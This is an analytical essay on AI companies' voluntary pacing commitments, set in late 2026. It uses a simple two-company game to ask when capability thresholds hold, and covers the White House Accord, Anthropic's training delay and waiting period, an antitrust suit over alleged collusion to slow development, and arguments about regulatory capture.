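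The 2026 commitments probably did not displace a federal law that autumn either. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reported that Trump had called the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX", so he was unlikely to sign a strict law. The commitments could matter more from January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress and companies can point to the controls they have already accepted.

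Lobbying offers more direct evidence of delay. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says Anthropic has supported exactly one federal bill, an industry draft from October 2026. According to Common Dreams, the draft would have overridden certain state AI laws and stopped the government from blocking dangerous models unless they threatened imminent catastrophic harm. A month later Amodei wrote that federal law should set a minimum and states should be free to go further. Bullock has the impression that people at Anthropic now call the draft a mistake, but he doesn't find that explanation plausible.

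Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, an earlier proposal to start with light regulation, would have required developers to disclose how they test for and reduce severe risks. It would also have barred states from passing several kinds of AI law for three years, which it described as a period for learning. Voluntary thresholds alone leave legislatures free to act, unlike a scheme that also forbids stricter laws.

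### Two companies at a threshold

The other objection is that only the careful company is put at a disadvantage. A simple two-player game shows when this is true. Suppose that Tarn and a rival, Brae, each have an AI model about to cross a threshold. Each company can hold at the threshold until its safeguards are ready, or cross without waiting. The table gives the payoffs for each outcome, with Tarn's first.

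| | Brae holds | Brae crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn holds | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Tarn crosses | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Brae holds, Tarn gets 5 by crossing and 4 by holding. If Brae crosses, Tarn gets 2 by crossing and nothing by holding. Tarn therefore does better by crossing whatever Brae does, and the same is true for Brae. Both cross and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would each get if both held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to hold don't solve it, because each company gains by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own.

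A penalty can change Tarn's choice if the expected penalty, which is its size multiplied by the chance that a company has to pay it, is large enough. Suppose crossing brings a penalty of 5 with a 30% chance, for an expected penalty of 1.5. If Brae holds, crossing is now worth 3.5 to Tarn and holding is worth 4, so Tarn will hold if it expects Brae to hold. If Brae crosses, crossing is worth 0.5 to Tarn and holding is still worth nothing, so Tarn will cross if it expects Brae to cross. Any expected penalty between 1 and 2 has this effect. If the chance of paying rises to 50%, the expected penalty is 2.5, and Tarn does better by holding whatever Brae does. SB 53's maximum fine, which Anthropic could earn in minutes, would presumably amount to a small fraction of a point, too little to change Tarn's choice.

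Without the penalty, a non-binding threshold can be enough if crossing alone is worth only 3, perhaps because customers and staff leave a company that breaks its word. If Brae holds, Tarn gets 4 by holding and 3 by crossing, so neither company has a reason to cross first. The threshold may still fail, because Tarn does better by crossing if it expects Brae to cross.

Whether Tarn should hold depends on how likely it thinks Brae is to hold. If Tarn puts that probability at *q*, holding is worth 4*q* on average and crossing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Holding is therefore better only when *q* exceeds two-thirds. An inspector who could assure each company that the other was holding would make holding the better choice, as the penalty does in the first version.

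It is harder to trust a larger group of rivals to hold. Suppose Tarn has four rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of holding, and that if any one crosses, those that hold get nothing. The chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That is just under the two-thirds Tarn needs to justify holding, so it crosses even though it trusts each rival individually.

### How much does a company gain by going alone?

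Public statements can't show which version of the game AI companies are in. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want common limits, but in both versions each company prefers mutual restraint to a race. A company that planned to cross a threshold anyway would also have a reason to praise restraint, since it gains if its rival holds back.

There is some evidence that companies gain an advantage by continuing development while others slow down. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for shared standards, according to the news site Anews. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a hostile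 account of Amodei's plans, notes that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, while Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model.

Fixed costs add to the pressure. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade and can't cancel about 80% of it. The part it can't cancel comes to roughly $41 billion a year, which Anthropic owes whether or not it is training a frontier model.

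But restraint can also bring rewards. Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. He claims that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company, though OpenAI's promise to match the embedded evaluators is consistent with it. Investors didn't obviously punish Anthropic's delay either. Its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), although a newly listed share can move that much for many reasons.

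Companies probably differ in how much they gain from keeping voluntary limits. A company that markets itself as careful has more to lose by breaking a promise, while one that has fallen behind has more to gain by ignoring limits its competitors keep. Voluntary limits can fail even if most companies are willing to keep them, because those companies have to account for the one that won't. Lawfare quotes Amodei's view that AI will need both voluntary action and government rules "that bind everyone", and interprets him as wanting those rules mainly where companies face this kind of collective action problem.

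### What was in force by December 2026

On 29 September the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page text commits them to four layers of control: internal monitoring, a team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's statement that making the four layers law "may make sense" once AI has developed further.

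That remark sets no date or condition for legislation. None of the four layers is a capability threshold either, so an auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring worked perfectly, however dangerous its models became. The Accord doesn't create a common auditor or a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump called it "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* says it isn't legally enforceable. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign.

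Opinions of the Accord were predictably divided. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered the Accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

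Embedded evaluators may be more useful for common limits, because they can see what a company does with a model before release. Anthropic works with METR, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US government's AI testing centre. An evaluator could provide the trust that the second version of the game requires, but only if it is allowed to tell rivals or the public whether the company has kept to its limits. METR's November report is a step towards this, although the missing evidence limits how much a rival could rely on it.

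Anthropic has also slowed itself down by postponing the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said that no safety incident had prompted it, and he didn't attribute it to a capability threshold.

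The delay is partial, because small-scale research continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, but the Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that the company had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November.

The other measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its researchers may not use the model to make future models more capable. They may use it for safety and security work once they have checked that it is safe to use internally. The aim is to give people time to study a model before it is used to build its successor. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

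A 14-day wait to use a new model would set a company back by less than 14 days, because its researchers can keep using the previous one. Suppose the new model would make research 50% faster. In 14 days, it would let them do work that takes 21 days with the old model, so waiting would leave them 7 days' work behind. They could make that up in under 5 days once they had the new model. On the same assumption, waits of 60 and 90 days would set them back 20 and 30 days. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that works on AI safety, thinks even those waits are too short. He said that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating".

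Amodei's essay appeared on 30 November, within hours of a proposal from OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, starting with a threshold based on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. They built on Pachocki's essay and, according to Diario TI, gave government no specific role. Amodei wants an agency to set capability thresholds, with the power to block the training or use of a model that passes one without matching improvements in safety. He named no values for these thresholds, and Pachocki had named no first limit.

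| Measure | Status | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signed, with no legal force | Each company's auditors and board committee |
| Embedded evaluators | At work in Anthropic; OpenAI has made the same promise | The evaluators, as far as their access allows |
| Anthropic's training delay | In effect until January at least | Anthropic's staff, and perhaps its evaluators |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | On trial | Anthropic's staff, and perhaps its evaluators |
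| Pachocki's common limits | Proposal | Nobody named |
| OpenAI's shared thresholds | Proposal | No specific role for government |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | Proposal for a law | Government agencies or licensed testers |

The measures in effect therefore set no common capability threshold, and the proposals for one don't give a number. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that Pachocki didn't specify what safety milestone would let developers go past a limit or who would verify it. His one example of a milestone was a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. Until companies agree on such details, no company can break a common limit or prove to the others that it is keeping one.

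### The antitrust suit

Companies that try to agree on those details may run into competition law. On 18 September, four paying subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (the owner of Grok) and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies made an illegal pact to slow development, mostly on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and the leaders of the other three publicly agreed with him. The plaintiffs say slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

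The plaintiffs don't object to a company deciding by itself to slow down. Huamani quotes their complaint that the companies took a "shortcut" by agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability." American antitrust law generally makes the same distinction, allowing rivals to make similar choices independently but banning agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Public posts supporting an essay are rather thin evidence of an agreement, and a signed common limit with a date and a number would be much stronger evidence.

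In the first version of the game, a company that holds alone gets nothing, and the lawsuit targets the agreement that would let both companies hold. Crowell & Moring warn that the regular meetings promised in the White House Accord may also raise antitrust concerns. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin the work.

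A limit set by law would largely avoid this difficulty, since companies that obey the same statute don't need an agreement with each other. The AI Futures Project suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although its earlier plan put international coordination first. A domestic law would leave American companies worried about foreign rivals, but it would at least bind their closest competitors.

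### Who writes the rules?

Many critics see common limits as a way for the leading companies to protect their position. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules for companies that can afford "armies of lawyers" let incumbents set the terms and keep newcomers out. He also fears the officials who could shut a model down. China Daily made a similar complaint about countries, calling Amodei's first plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

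Amodei's proposed law would cover only frontier companies, which partly answers Le Pogam. But a start-up would face the rules as soon as it caught up, and Lawfare reports that start-ups doubt whether revenue-based exemptions spare them the burden. Smaller developers have some reason to be suspicious of how officials consult the industry. In August 2026 the White House discussed frontier-model regulation with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller companies were unhappy about the secrecy.

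Leading companies also draft proposals for the laws they would have to obey. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that most early commentary was about why OpenAI had written it. The institute's reviewer thought it more useful to ask what would make the framework work, and found that the listed obligations have to be met in order and depend on prerequisites the blueprint doesn't state.

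Le Pogam fears rules that are too burdensome, and Westover and Sheffield fear rules that are too weak, but the same rule could be both. A duty to produce long reports is expensive for a small company, costs a large one almost nothing, and may not make either company's models safer. A clear capability limit, by contrast, would mostly restrain the leading companies, because they would reach it first. Companies that wanted only to keep out competitors would therefore have little reason to propose such a limit, though they might propose one without specifying the number.

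Bullock suggests finding out what Anthropic wants by having someone write the strong federal bill that Amodei's essay describes, then asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill. Amodei has promised to make such a law one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will oppose the bill, but says he would love to be wrong.
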